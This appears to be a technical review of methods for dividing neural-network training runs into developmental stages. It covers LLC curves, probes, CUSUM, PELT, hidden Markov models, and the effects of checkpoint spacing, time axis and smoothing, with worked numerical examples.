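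A large share of the final normalization weights reach zero during LR3 and LR4, and in LR4 the collapse spreads to earlier layers. This happens without weight decay, a technique that pushes weights toward zero. The collapse may explain part of the fall in the LLC, because weights that handle an ignored coordinate can change without affecting the loss. If each parameter that stops mattering lowers the LLC by 1/2, the fall of 56.4 over the two stages corresponds to about 113 of the model's 51,717 parameters. However, this argument holds only if the weights reach exactly zero, and the team does not claim to have shown that the collapse caused the fall.

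Behavior in LR3 and LR4 changes mainly on unusual inputs. The team scaled the inputs by a gain *g* and tracked the error over training. Between steps 1,000 and 4,000, the model's outputs shrank rapidly on inputs of unusual scale, and by step 23,000 it had recovered on moderately large inputs. Between steps 75,000 and 130,000, performance deteriorated for *g* above about 3. This decline ends near the boundary at step 126,000, but the changes at steps 4,000, 23,000 and 75,000 fall inside stages. The team suggests that these three changes may mark substages of LR2 and LR3. In LR5, performance on inputs of unusual scale was roughly constant.

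### Setting a boundary with a probe alone

A probe can also define a boundary without an LLC curve. In an early example, Olsson and colleagues calculated the in-context learning score throughout training and used its derivative to select a window in which the score changes abruptly, from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. In-context learning lowered the loss by less than 0.15 nats before the window and by about 0.4 nats afterward. They then marked the same window on plots of other measurements. Induction heads formed within it, the loss curve had a small bump, and the path of the models' per-token losses changed direction.

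This rule gives the two edges of a jump instead of a single step, and the edges depend on how steep a slope has to be to count. For the first climb of the invented score in the opening section, a cutoff at half the maximum slope gives a window from about step 2,120 to step 3,880. A cutoff at a tenth of the maximum gives a window about twice as wide, from about step 1,180 to step 4,820. The midpoint is step 3,000 in both cases, so the center of a jump is more reliable than its edges, at least when the climb is symmetrical.

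Hoogland and colleagues trained their language model on 102,400 tokens per step, so LM4 runs from about 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens. This overlaps with the change that Olsson and colleagues report in their small models at 1 to 3 billion tokens. In this case, the start and end of a jump in behavior roughly coincide with two pauses in the LLC curve, although one method is used to find jumps and the other to find pauses.

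The conclusions of Olsson and colleagues depended little on which token positions they chose. They also looked at how the loss changes with position, rather than comparing only two tokens. Before the window, the loss mostly stopped improving after about the 50th token. After the window, it kept improving beyond that point. The timing is less precise in their larger models, which had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, with the step number doubling each time. In the four smaller models of this series, only one checkpoint falls inside the window, at about 4.3 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues accept that simultaneous changes are weaker evidence when checkpoints are this far apart.

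Another type of rule dates an ability by when the model first succeeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) applies this rule to individual prompts in Pythia, using ten seeds for each model size. The point of emergence is the first step at which the correct token is the model's top prediction. Binary search finds the first successful checkpoint among 154 in about eight tests. The estimated step is the midpoint between that checkpoint and the previous one, so it can be wrong by up to half the distance between them. The search works only if a model never loses an ability after gaining it, which the researchers report was true in their tests.

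### Dating abilities in larger models

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) dates when the parts of a circuit form during the training of OLMo-2, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers compared prompts that use two labels twice each with prompts that use four labels once each. They tested whether the model copies a repeated label, withholds a label that has appeared only once, and can retrieve a label by class.

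Both the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models could copy at the first checkpoint tested, after 21 and 42 billion tokens respectively. Copying in the smaller model already depended on particular heads. Removing 16 heads that attend to duplicate tokens changed its margin in favor of the repeated label from +0.11 to −1.96. Withholding came later:

| Training step, smaller model | Share of single-use prompts that still got a label |
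|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.63 |
| 50,000 | 0.73 |
| 150,000 | 0.60 |
| 400,000 | 0.13 |
| 900,000 | 0.03 |
| 1,900,000 | 0.17 |

The researchers place this change between 315 and 839 billion tokens, the third and fourth checkpoints in the table. The share fell from 18 of 30 prompts to 4 of 30, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the interval is wide, and the change within it could have been sudden or gradual. The larger model already withheld labels at its first checkpoint, which sets only an upper limit on when the ability appeared. Retrieval by class came last, and the smaller model never learned it.

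The order is more certain than the dates because the later parts of the circuit depend on the earlier ones. The early result for copying, at 21 billion tokens, is consistent with Olsson and colleagues but cannot confirm their date, because their window ends at about a quarter of that count. Broader surveys of skills have the same problem. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares nine models from four families, with checkpoints roughly every 20 billion tokens, so the entire transition described by Olsson and colleagues would fit between two checkpoints.

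Structural probes of OLMo-2 again show internal change preceding behavioral change. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) examines how the 7-billion-parameter model represents questions about people mentioned in a text. At 5 billion training tokens, the model organized these questions by the person's name. The difference between its internal representations of two people stayed almost the same when their order of mention was reversed (cosine similarity 0.98). The model then switched to organizing the questions by order of mention, but only later could it use that order to answer them.

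### Jumps created by the score

In 2022, Wei and co-authors reported that some abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. Schaeffer and co-authors objected in 2023 that the suddenness came from how researchers scored the answers. The objection applies equally to changes during training. Suppose a model must get ten tokens right and its errors are independent. If its accuracy on each token rises from 80 to 90 to 99 percent, its chance of a fully correct answer rises from 11 to 35 to 90 percent. A score that counts only fully correct answers can therefore stay near zero for most of the time the underlying skill is improving.

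The scoring rule can also move a boundary. If we date an ability by when the model is right half the time, a one-token answer qualifies at 50 percent accuracy per token, but a ten-token answer does not qualify until 93 percent, so the same gradual improvement gets two dates. Under the top-prediction rule, if the correct token's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.32 while the strongest alternative stays at 0.31, we date the ability to that step even though the model has hardly changed.

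Barez and colleagues conclude that this explains some reported jumps but not all. They cite studies that found sharp changes in continuous scores, in the losses on individual examples and in internal representations during single training runs. The evidence from Olsson and colleagues is of this kind, because the in-context learning score and the prefix-matching score are both continuous.

Even a continuous score can make a change look more abrupt than it is. An attention head, for example, converts its raw scores into attention weights with an exponential function. Suppose a head attends over 100 positions, and the raw score of one position rises steadily from 0 to 8 while the others stay at 0. That position's share of the attention is 7 percent when its raw score is 2 and 80 percent when it is 6, so most of the visible change happens in the middle half of a steady process. Prefix-matching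 scores are averages of attention weights, so a sharp rise in one does not prove that the head's parameters changed sharply at that moment.

The dispute has therefore narrowed. Barez and colleagues recommend checking any reported transition with continuous scores, but leave open which jumps in behavior reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms. This is a practical reason to keep the underlying score as well as the share of correct answers when locating boundaries.

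Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, do this for grammar. They trained a version of Meta's OPT model on 100 million words and tested it on 67 categories of sentence pairs, with 1,000 pairs in each. One sentence in every pair breaks a grammatical rule. Instead of counting how often the model preferred the correct sentence, they calculated

log(Σ perplexity of correct sentences) − log(Σ perplexity of incorrect sentences)

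where perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token. A negative gap means that the model finds the correct sentences more likely overall. In 24 categories, the average gap was positive both early and late in training, so the model had settled on the wrong preference.

Their gap shows the strength and direction of a preference, which accuracy can hide. But it is sensitive to outliers because it adds perplexities before taking the logarithm. One sentence with a perplexity of 10,000 counts as much as 100 sentences with a perplexity of 100, so a few strange sentences could shift a category's apparent boundary.

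### Probes compared with geometric measures

Hoogland and colleagues call the LLC an "unsupervised" alternative to probes because it can detect a change without anyone first understanding the mechanism. Their own probes depended on that understanding, since they could look for previous-token and induction heads only because earlier work had explained the circuit. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually develop progress measures, internal scores that track a mechanism as it forms, by studying the finished mechanism and then going back through the checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues also searched for changes to match boundaries they had already identified, which makes the matches less surprising.

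A null probe result can mean that nothing happened, that the model cannot do the task, or that the researchers tested the wrong thing. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* reports an example of the second possibility. Pythia-1.4B performed at chance at all six checkpoints tested, so its results don't show the order in which the circuit's parts form.

Geometric measures require no guess, but they do not explain the change. They can also miss small changes. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large developments, such as in-context learning, to produce separate plateaus in the LLC curve. Other geometric measures are even harder to match to particular abilities. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) uses RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions a model's representations effectively occupy. In three Pythia models, RankMe fell by 50 to 90 percent between the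 start of training and steps 32 to 256, then partly recovered. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, this drop came about 49,000 steps before a difficult ability appeared. On all seven standard benchmarks, RankMe reached its minimum in the same early period but provided no such early signal. It may indicate that a model is reorganizing, but it cannot show when later abilities will appear.

Some newer methods try to identify both when a model changes and what it learns. Barez and colleagues describe POLCA, which groups training examples whose losses change in similar ways. Each group suggests a concept that the model learned at a particular point, even if the overall loss curve shows no sign of it. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) instead looks for features, which are recurring patterns in a model's internal activity. A crosscoder learns one set of features for several checkpoints, with separate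 weights for each checkpoint. The size of a feature's weights at a checkpoint indicates how strongly the feature is present. Researchers can therefore see when a feature appears or fades, but they still have to work out what it means.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies a similar idea to the part of a model that turns internal vectors into token predictions. In three Pythia models, this part reorganized most between steps 512 and 1,600, around 1 percent of the way through training. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the peak was between steps 9,000 and 28,000, a similar fraction of its main training phase. The Pythia window includes step 1,430, when the learning rate finishes its initial rise, so the schedule may have influenced the timing. The histories of individual features also depended on which checkpoints the analysis included. In Pythia-1B, 24 percent of features peaked early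 and then faded in the main analysis, compared with only 0.02 percent when the analysis started at step 256.

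## General algorithms for dividing a training run

Statisticians have general algorithms for finding boundaries in any series of measurements, including an LLC curve, a probe score or the size of a model's weights. The algorithms need no theory of what a stage is, but someone still has to choose the measurements and a setting that controls how readily a new stage begins. We can follow three of them on an invented score from nine checkpoints:

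| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 12 |

The score stays near 1, then near 8, then near 12, so most people would divide it into three stages, with boundaries at the jumps between levels. The LLC slope rule places boundaries where the curve flattens, so it can divide the same curve differently.

### CUSUM

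E. S. Page introduced CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) in 1954 to monitor a process while it is running. It adds up deviations from a baseline and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. If *v* is the distance of a new measurement from the baseline in standard deviations, the running total *S* becomes

max(0, *S* + *v* − 0.5)

The 0.5 is a slack term that keeps small random deviations from building up. A second total, with the sign of *v* reversed, detects decreases.

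We can take the first baseline from checkpoints 1 to 3, which have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and set the threshold at 5. After the first alarm, we start again with a baseline from checkpoints 4 to 6, which have a mean of 8 and the same standard deviation.

| Checkpoint | Score | Baseline mean | *v* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
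| 4 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 (alarm) |
| 7 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 13 | 8 | 5 | 7.0 (alarm) |

The second alarm comes one checkpoint late, because a single score at the new level is not enough to pass the threshold. We can correct for this by going back to the last point where *S* was zero, which puts the boundary after checkpoint 6. Small shifts take much longer to detect. If a score settles 0.9 standard deviations above the baseline, *S* grows by only 0.4 per checkpoint and takes thirteen checkpoints to pass 5.

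### Penalized segmentation

Penalized segmentation works on the finished series. It chooses the set of boundaries that minimizes

(total cost of the stages) + penalty × (number of boundaries)

The usual measure of a stage's error is the sum of the squared deviations from its mean. More boundaries always allow a closer fit, so without a penalty for each boundary, every checkpoint would become its own stage. A boundary is worth adding only if it reduces the total error by more than the penalty.

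| Stages | Boundaries after checkpoints | Total cost | Penalties that give this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 192 | above 162 |
| 2 | 3 | 30 | 24 to 162 |
| 3 | 3, 6 | 6 | 1.5 to 24 |
| 6 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 9 | all | 0 | below 0.5 |

The first boundary reduces the cost by 162 and the second by 24, but a third would reduce it by only 1.5. Any penalty between 1.5 and 24 therefore gives three stages, and since that range spans a factor of 16, three is a fairly safe answer. Under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard rule for comparing models, the penalty is about 2 × (noise variance) × log *n* for *n* measurements. With nine measurements and a noise variance of 1, the penalty is 2 × log 9 ≈ 4.4, which gives three stages.

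There are 256 ways to divide nine checkpoints into stages and about 10⁴⁶ ways to divide 154. PELT, which Killick and co-authors published in 2012, finds the best division without trying them all. It works forward through the series and stores the score of the best division up to each checkpoint. For each new checkpoint, it then only has to find where the latest stage began.

With a penalty of 10, the lowest cost up to checkpoint 6 is 14, with one boundary after checkpoint 3. At checkpoint 7, continuing the second stage raises the cost to 20.75, and starting a third would raise it to 24, so PELT does not add a boundary. At checkpoint 8, the cost is 35.2 if the second stage continues and 26 if a third starts after checkpoint 6, so PELT adds a boundary there. Later measurements can therefore change how PELT divides earlier ones.

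PELT saves time by discarding options that can no longer have the lowest cost. At checkpoint 4, a series with no boundary has a cost of 29. The best division has a cost of 12, and placing another boundary right after checkpoint 4 would raise that to 22. PELT drops the option with no boundary because its cost will stay higher than that of the division with the added boundary, whatever scores follow.

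### Change points in grammar and probe scores

Manna and colleagues applied both approaches to each of their grammatical categories to find when the perplexity gap between correct and incorrect sentences changed. Their checkpoints run from step 100 to step 30,800. For the method they call CUSUM, they calculated the difference between the mean gap before and after every possible boundary, then chose the boundary with the largest difference. Unlike the running alarm described above, this method has no threshold, so it returns a change point even for pure noise.

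Choosing the boundary with the largest difference between the means before and after it also works poorly when change is gradual. If a series rises in a straight line, this difference is the same at every possible boundary, so a slight irregularity can move the estimate to either end. The reduction in squared-error cost uses the same two means, but multiplies the square of their difference by *t*(*T* − *t*)/*T*, where *t* of the *T* checkpoints come before the boundary. This multiplier is small near the ends of the series, where one of the means is calculated from few checkpoints, so a slight irregularity is less likely to move the estimate there. In the nine-checkpoint example, the means on either side of the first boundary are 1 and 10, so the reduction in cost is (3 × 6/9) × 9² = 162, as in the table.

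For the second approach, the team used ruptures, a Python library that includes PELT, with a cost based on the similarity between measurements instead of squared deviations. (The printed formula adds up the similarities within a stage, so minimizing it would group unlike checkpoints together. The standard cost subtracts them.) The two methods often disagree:

| Model's preference | Categories | Average step, CUSUM | Average step, ruptures |
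|---|---|---|---|
| Correct early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong early, correct late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

For causative verbs, CUSUM placed the boundary at step 30,000, almost the end of training, and ruptures placed it at step 8,200. For the gender of reflexive pronouns, CUSUM placed it at step 2,300 and ruptures at step 9,750. The ruptures averages support the team's view that the model's correct and incorrect grammatical preferences take shape at about the same time, but the CUSUM averages suggest that late corrections happen much later. Reporting only one method would give a misleading impression of certainty.

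In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) applied PELT to 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M. The index measures how abruptly linguistic information becomes available from one layer to the next. To calculate it, Rahbar trained a linear classifier on each layer, plotted accuracy against layer and measured the steepness of the best-fitting S-curve. PELT put a boundary at step 256. The index averaged 39.57 before the boundary and 66.02 after. Rahbar interprets this as a transition that comes before induction heads form at around step 2,000.

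The evidence for this boundary is weak because it depends on one index value, near 300 at step 1,000, which Rahbar considers a likely fitting artifact. The ten checkpoints from step 256 onward average about 66. Without the value near 300, the other nine average about 40, almost exactly the average before the boundary. PELT could not put that value in a stage of its own because Rahbar required every stage to contain at least three checkpoints.

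Rahbar does not report the penalty, which makes the comparison with Pythia-1.4B hard to interpret. PELT found no boundary in that model, although its index ranged from 100 to 291 between steps 128 and 1,000 and stayed near zero from step 4,000. With a squared-error cost, a boundary between those periods would reduce the total cost several times as much as the boundary at step 256 does in the smaller model. If both models had the same penalty, and it was low enough to produce the smaller model's boundary, it should also have produced one in the larger model.

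### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model (HMM) represents training as movement between a few hidden states, each with its own typical measurements. A boundary is a point where the most probable state changes. The model's parameters are a mean and a spread for each state, and the probability of moving from each state to every other.

In the nine-checkpoint example, suppose that the states have means of 1, 8 and 12 and a standard deviation of 1. At each checkpoint, the process has a 90 percent chance of staying in its state and a 5 percent chance of moving to each of the others. The score of 11 at checkpoint 7 is 3 away from the second state's mean and 1 away from the third's. Switching to the third state raises the log probability of that score by (3² − 1²)/2 = 4 and lowers the log probability of the transition by log(0.90/0.05) = 2.9, so the switch increases the total.

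To fit an isolated score of 11 at checkpoint 5, the HMM would have to switch to the third state and back. The two switches would lower the log-probability by 5.8 and the better fit would raise it by only 4, so the HMM would treat the score as noise. The chance of switching therefore acts as the penalty. On the scale of squared deviations, the penalty is 2 × 2.9 = 5.8 per switch, well within the range that gives three stages.

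Researchers usually estimate the parameters of a hidden Markov model (HMM) with the Baum–Welch algorithm. It starts from a guess, calculates how probable each state is at each checkpoint, uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats. An HMM can combine many measurements, allow a run to return to an earlier state, and describe several runs with the same states. But researchers have to choose the number of states, often with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

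Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, introduced this approach to training runs. They summarized each checkpoint with 14 measurements of its weights, such as their overall size and variance, and put the measurements on a common scale. For each task, they trained networks with 40 seeds, held out a fifth of the runs and chose the number of states that gave the lowest BIC on those runs. They then drew a training map, a diagram of the states and the moves between them.

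One task was addition modulo 113, on which small transformers often show grokking. The runs took different routes through the map, and those with longer routes tended to learn the general solution later. On the fast route, the overall size of the weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations. On the slower routes it initially fell by 0.59 or 2.08, so both too small and too large a drop went with a delay. In contrast, all 40 runs of an image classifier followed a single route. When the team removed two features that stabilize its training, the route forked:

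| First move in the destabilized classifier | Runs that made it | Average step at which accuracy passed the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fast branch | 29 of 40 | 3,530 |
| Slow branch | 12 of 40 | 7,260 |

(The counts add up to 41 because a run could take the slow branch, return and then take the fast one.)

The maps are useful for comparing runs, but their boundaries do not necessarily mark changes in behavior. In the addition task, the network memorized its training examples within the first state. When Hu and colleagues stabilized training on this task, the map became a single route. The HMM placed memorization and generalization in different states, but neither event fell at a boundary between states.

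van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the analysis on language models. They trained nine new seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, giving ten runs per size and 154 checkpoints per run. They used five states for every size, a number close to the best by the BIC. (They describe standardizing each checkpoint across seeds. Taken literally, this would remove the trend that the seeds share, so they probably standardized over whole runs.) The table gives the average step of each move between states, with the standard deviation across seeds. The figures for the largest model leave out two unstable runs.

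| Parameters | First move | Second move | Third move | Fourth move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31 million | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
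| 410 million | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

In the four smaller sizes, the seeds agree closely. Distinct stages could explain this agreement, but so could a smooth trend that all the seeds share. If we divide a steady trend into a fixed number of levels, the best levels have equal lengths. In the 14-million-parameter model, dividing the training after step 5,000 into four equal parts would put the boundaries at steps 39,500, 74,000 and 108,500. All three are within one standard deviation of the HMM's boundaries. The larger models fit this pattern less well, although a trend that slows over time would produce shorter stages early on, as in the 160-million-parameter model.

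The boundaries also miss the most noticeable change in behavior, which happens near step 1,000, when the models stop giving essentially random answers and their accuracy starts to improve. The HMM's first boundary comes later for every model size, usually by several thousand steps. One reason may be that only 11 of the 154 checkpoints come before step 1,000, and an HMM weights every checkpoint equally.

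The HMM was better at identifying unusual runs. Two runs of the largest model had loss spikes and finished with unusually poor accuracy. Both entered the third state early and never made the usual transition to the fourth. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the two runs began to deviate long before their scores suffered. However, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final accuracy reliably, so the method would have saved little compute.

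*Leap+Verify* (McEntire, 2026) uses a simpler rule with no hidden states. It measures how similar the model's internal activity is at each checkpoint and the one before, then applies fixed thresholds to label the checkpoint chaotic, transitional or stable. McEntire reports that the boundary between chaotic and transitional varied by at most 50 steps, the spacing between checkpoints, across five seeds. But the runs shared a learning-rate schedule, so this agreement does not show that the thresholds separate different kinds of development.

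### A test with a known answer

In most training runs, nobody knows where the boundaries should be. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, tested boundary detectors on a case where their results could be checked independently. Kakati trained small image encoders, which turn images into vectors, without labels. A simulator generated every image from three known factors, two for the shape of a pattern and one for its energy. At each checkpoint, Kakati measured how accurately a linear formula could recover these factors from the encoder's vectors.

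In nine of the ten standard runs, this accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly. Kakati located the onset of the drop by measuring the known factors, and had not planted the drop or set its timing. Kakati defined the onset as the first checkpoint after the peak at which accuracy had fallen by a fifth of its eventual drop. Kakati chose this rule after inspecting most of the runs, but the rule did not use the signals under test.

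Kakati tested whether a detector could find the onset of a decline from signals that need no labels, such as the training loss or RankMe. The tests applied CUSUM and two related alarm methods to these signals and their variants, in about 160 combinations of signal, method and threshold procedure. An alarm counted as timely if it came within ten epochs of the onset, where an epoch is a block of 64,000 images. The best combinations raised timely alarms for 9 of the 26 scored declines, but they also raised alarms in 2 to 7 of the 13 runs without a decline. Kakati picked these combinations after seeing the results, so they would probably perform worse on new runs.

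The signals were the main problem. Most of them kept improving during the decline, and eight of the eleven main signals had better values in the declining runs than in the others. One further signal worked far better, but Kakati had computed it by mistake using knowledge of the image factors, which would not be available in a real training run. With thresholds based on control runs, CUSUM on this signal detected 23 to 25 of the 26 declines, with at most one false alarm.

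The ten-epoch window was also strict because Kakati saved a checkpoint only every ten epochs after epoch 20, which left a detector just one checkpoint after the onset in which to respond. A researcher dividing a finished run could use all the later checkpoints, so we cannot judge from this test how well PELT or an HMM would perform.

For language models, the result is mainly a warning. It comes from encoders with about 0.7 million parameters, one image simulator and one main training method. An encoder that learned by filling in missing parts of the same images never declined in ten runs. Still, the test shows that a network can lose something it has learned while general measures of its training improve. If a language model did the same, a better algorithm for dividing its loss curve would not reveal the change.

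### Assumptions that training data strain

The simplest versions of these algorithms assume that a measurement stays at one level, jumps to another and stays there, but measurements often change gradually during training. For example, a score might rise by 1 at each checkpoint, from 1 at the first to 12 at the twelfth. With a penalty of 10, squared-error segmentation divides this series into three equal stages, even though the score rises at the same rate throughout. The nine-checkpoint series also has three stages at this penalty, so we cannot tell from the number of stages whether the jumps are real.

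We can reduce this problem by fitting a straight line to each stage instead of a constant level. The steady rise then needs only one stage, and a boundary marks a change in slope rather than a jump in level.

The usual penalties and alarm thresholds also assume that measurement errors are independent. Neighboring checkpoints share most of their history, and researchers often test them on the same inputs, so their errors tend to be similar. Suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.8 for neighboring checkpoints, 0.64 for those two apart, and so on. An average over 100 checkpoints is then only about as precise as an average over 11 independent ones. If we estimate the noise from the differences between neighbors, we get only a fifth of its true variance. A penalty based on that estimate is five times too small, and the algorithm will find too many stages.

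All three algorithms also treat consecutive checkpoints as equally spaced unless the user adjusts for the actual spacing. Step 256 is the tenth of 19 checkpoints in Rahbar's series, so PELT treats it as the midpoint, even though it comes less than 0.2 percent of the way through training.

Thresholds based on other training runs avoid some of these assumptions. Kakati set each threshold 10 percent above the highest value the detector reached in control runs, which had the same checkpoint spacing and similar correlations between errors. But each version of the network had only four control runs, too few to estimate a false-alarm rate precisely, and the controls used a different distribution of shapes from the runs being tested.

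## Checkpoint spacing, smoothing and thresholds

All of these methods work from a limited set of checkpoints, and most also need a time axis, a smoothing width and a threshold. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their boundaries depend on such choices. The effect of these choices is often easy to calculate, and it is much larger for shoulders in a curve than for clear peaks and troughs.

### How spacing limits precision

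Suppose a probe score jumps between checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000. The jump could have happened at any step in that range, so we know its position only to within a factor of two. Fitting a smooth curve may give a more exact answer, such as step 1,380, but the extra precision comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

Peaks and shoulders are harder to place than jumps. Suppose checkpoints were saved at steps 512, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. If a curve is highest at step 1,000, its true peak could be anywhere between steps 512 and 2,000, which differ by a factor of about four. A shoulder takes at least four checkpoints to recognize, because the slope has to be lower in the middle interval than in the intervals on either side. Here, the four checkpoints span a factor of about eight.

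Coarse spacing can also hide a brief stage. LM3 runs from step 6,500 to step 8,500, so a schedule that doubles the step number each time has at most one checkpoint inside it. To see the effect, we can join the published LLC values at the stage boundaries with straight lines on a logarithmic axis and keep only the checkpoints at steps 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000:

| Interval | Average slope against log time |
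|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 11.4 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 6.2 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 10.8 |

The LLC now rises throughout. The peak at step 6,500 and the trough at step 8,500 have merged into one shoulder, which would not count as a boundary with a tolerance below 6.2.

Both example models have much denser checkpoints than this. If the regression model's logarithmic checkpoints start at step 1, as assumed in the figures below, they are about 16 percent apart.

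| Boundary | Largest gap between nearby checkpoints | Gap as a share of the step number |
|---|---|---|
| End of LM1 (900) | 100 | 11% |
| End of LM2 (6,500) | 100 | 1.5% |
| End of LM4 (17,000) | 100 | 0.6% |
| End of LR1 (1,000) | about 160 | 16% |
| End of LR2 (40,000) | about 5,000 | 13% |
| End of LR3 (126,000) | about 5,000 | 4% |
| End of LR4 (320,000) | about 5,000 | 1.6% |

Evenly spaced checkpoints give the poorest relative precision early in training, when the model changes fastest. Hoogland and colleagues analyzed only a tenth of the language model's saved checkpoints, so they could place the end of LM1 more precisely without retraining. They call it remarkable that the one-layer and two-layer models learn token pairs by the same checkpoint. But because the analyzed checkpoints are 100 steps apart, we can only tell that the times agree to within about 11 percent.

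### How a smooth bend becomes a corner

When we plot a path through function space, we usually join the checkpoints with straight lines. Suppose the path turns steadily through 90 degrees between steps 6,500 and 10,000, the period in which the language model's path appears to circle its first form. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the turn is spread over 35 intervals and the line changes direction by less than 3 degrees at each checkpoint. With a doubling schedule, at most one checkpoint falls inside the turn, so the plot shows a sharp corner.

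This is how Hoogland and colleagues explain the sharp turn in the earlier plots by Olsson and co-authors. In the 2024 version of their study, Hoogland and colleagues warn that logarithmic spacing can also create false corners, because it can leave few checkpoints around an important change.

False corners matter for trajectory PCA because the team counts a cusp in one plot as part of the evidence for a form. A simple test is to halve the checkpoint spacing and measure the angle again. The largest angle in a smooth bend should fall by about half, while a true corner should stay roughly as sharp. A turn that passes this test is not necessarily a stage boundary, since a random walk can also produce turns.

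### Linear and logarithmic time

Peaks and troughs stay at the same step in linear and log time, but a shoulder can move because its slope falls to a low positive value rather than to zero.

Let *x* = log(*t*/6,500), the distance from step 6,500 in log time, and suppose the slope against log time near that step is

*a* + *x*²

This slope is lowest at step 6,500, where it equals *a*. To get the slope against linear time, we divide by *t*. The division reduces later slopes more than earlier ones, so the minimum moves later. Setting the derivative of (*a* + *x*²)/*t* to zero gives *x*² − 2*x* + *a* = 0, and the minimum is at

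*x* = 1 − √(1 − *a*)

For *a* = 0.5, *x* is 0.293, and the boundary moves to 6,500 × e^0.293, or about step 8,700.

| Lowest slope against log time (*a*) | Boundary in log time | Boundary in linear time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| 0.1 | 6,500 | about 6,800 |
| 0.5 | 6,500 | about 8,700 |
| 0.9 | 6,500 | about 12,900 |
| above 1 | 6,500 | none |

When *a* is above 1, the ordinary slope falls continuously and the shoulder disappears. If the slope changes more sharply around the shoulder, as in *a* + *cx*² with a large *c*, we replace *a* with *a*/*c* in the formula, and the boundary moves less. The choice of axis therefore affects shallow, gradual shoulders the most.

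This problem could affect four boundaries, the shoulders at the ends of LM1, LM4, LR1 and LR3. It does not affect the boundary at step 6,500 in the real language model, because that boundary is a peak.

How strict a tolerance is also depends on the time axis. A tolerance of 0.001 per training step equals a log-time slope of 0.9 at step 900 but 17 at step 17,000, which is more than the average slope during LM4. A fixed tolerance in linear time would therefore be strict early in training and very loose later. Log time suits a curve that changes ever more slowly, but the flattest point in log time is not necessarily the true boundary. It would be better to report a shoulder's position on both axes.

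### Looser tolerances and extra stages

In the 2024 version of their study, Hoogland and colleagues loosened the tolerance for the regression model. This added four near-plateaus, which raised the number of stages from five to nine.

| Added boundary | Stage it divides | Other changes the team reports |
|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | LR2 | in-context learning emerges before this step; the response to inputs of unusual scale changes at about 4,000 |
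| 23,000 | LR2 | the gain from the fourth input to the eighth levels off; curvature stops rising at about 20,000 |
| 80,000 | LR3 | the response to inputs of unusual scale changes at about 75,000 |
| 220,000 | LR4 | layer normalization weights collapse beyond the final layer before this step |

The candidate at step 23,000 has the best support, because a behavioral probe changes at the same step and the curvature of the loss changes nearby. The candidate at 80,000 is within one checkpoint interval of the matching behavioral change. The candidate at 7,500 comes almost twice as late in training as the change in how the model responds to unusual inputs, and no change in the table occurs near step 220,000.

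How many boundaries the curvature measures detect depends on what counts as a match. Hoogland and colleagues measured curvature from the loss's second derivatives and found that it started falling at around step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising, and started rising again at around step 120,000. They described the curves in the same words in both versions of their paper, but credited the measures with detecting two of the four main boundaries in the 2024 version and only one in the 2025 version.

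The 2024 table of substages also labels the main boundary at step 320,000 a near-plateau. This may be a labeling error, because the LLC falls before this step and rises after it, so its slope should pass through zero.

We could avoid the sharp division between plateaus and near-plateaus by listing the slope at every candidate. A peak would have a slope of zero and a shoulder a higher slope, and readers could apply their own tolerance. The team's description of the procedure does not give the tolerance as a number, so we cannot tell how much looser the second setting was.

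### What smoothing removes

Smoothing reduces noise but also weakens real features, such as the shoulder described above. Averaging the slope *a* + *x*² with Gaussian weights of width *s* in log time gives *a* + *s*² + *x*². The shoulder stays at step 6,500, but its lowest slope increases by *s*². With *a* = 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.6, the shoulder counts as a boundary at *s* = 0.2, where the lowest slope is 0.54, but not at *s* = 0.4, where it is 0.66.

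More smoothing therefore has the same effect on a shoulder as a stricter tolerance. It also moves the linear-time boundary, because the larger minimum slope replaces *a* in the earlier formula. At *s* = 0.4, the boundary moves from step 8,700 to about 9,900.

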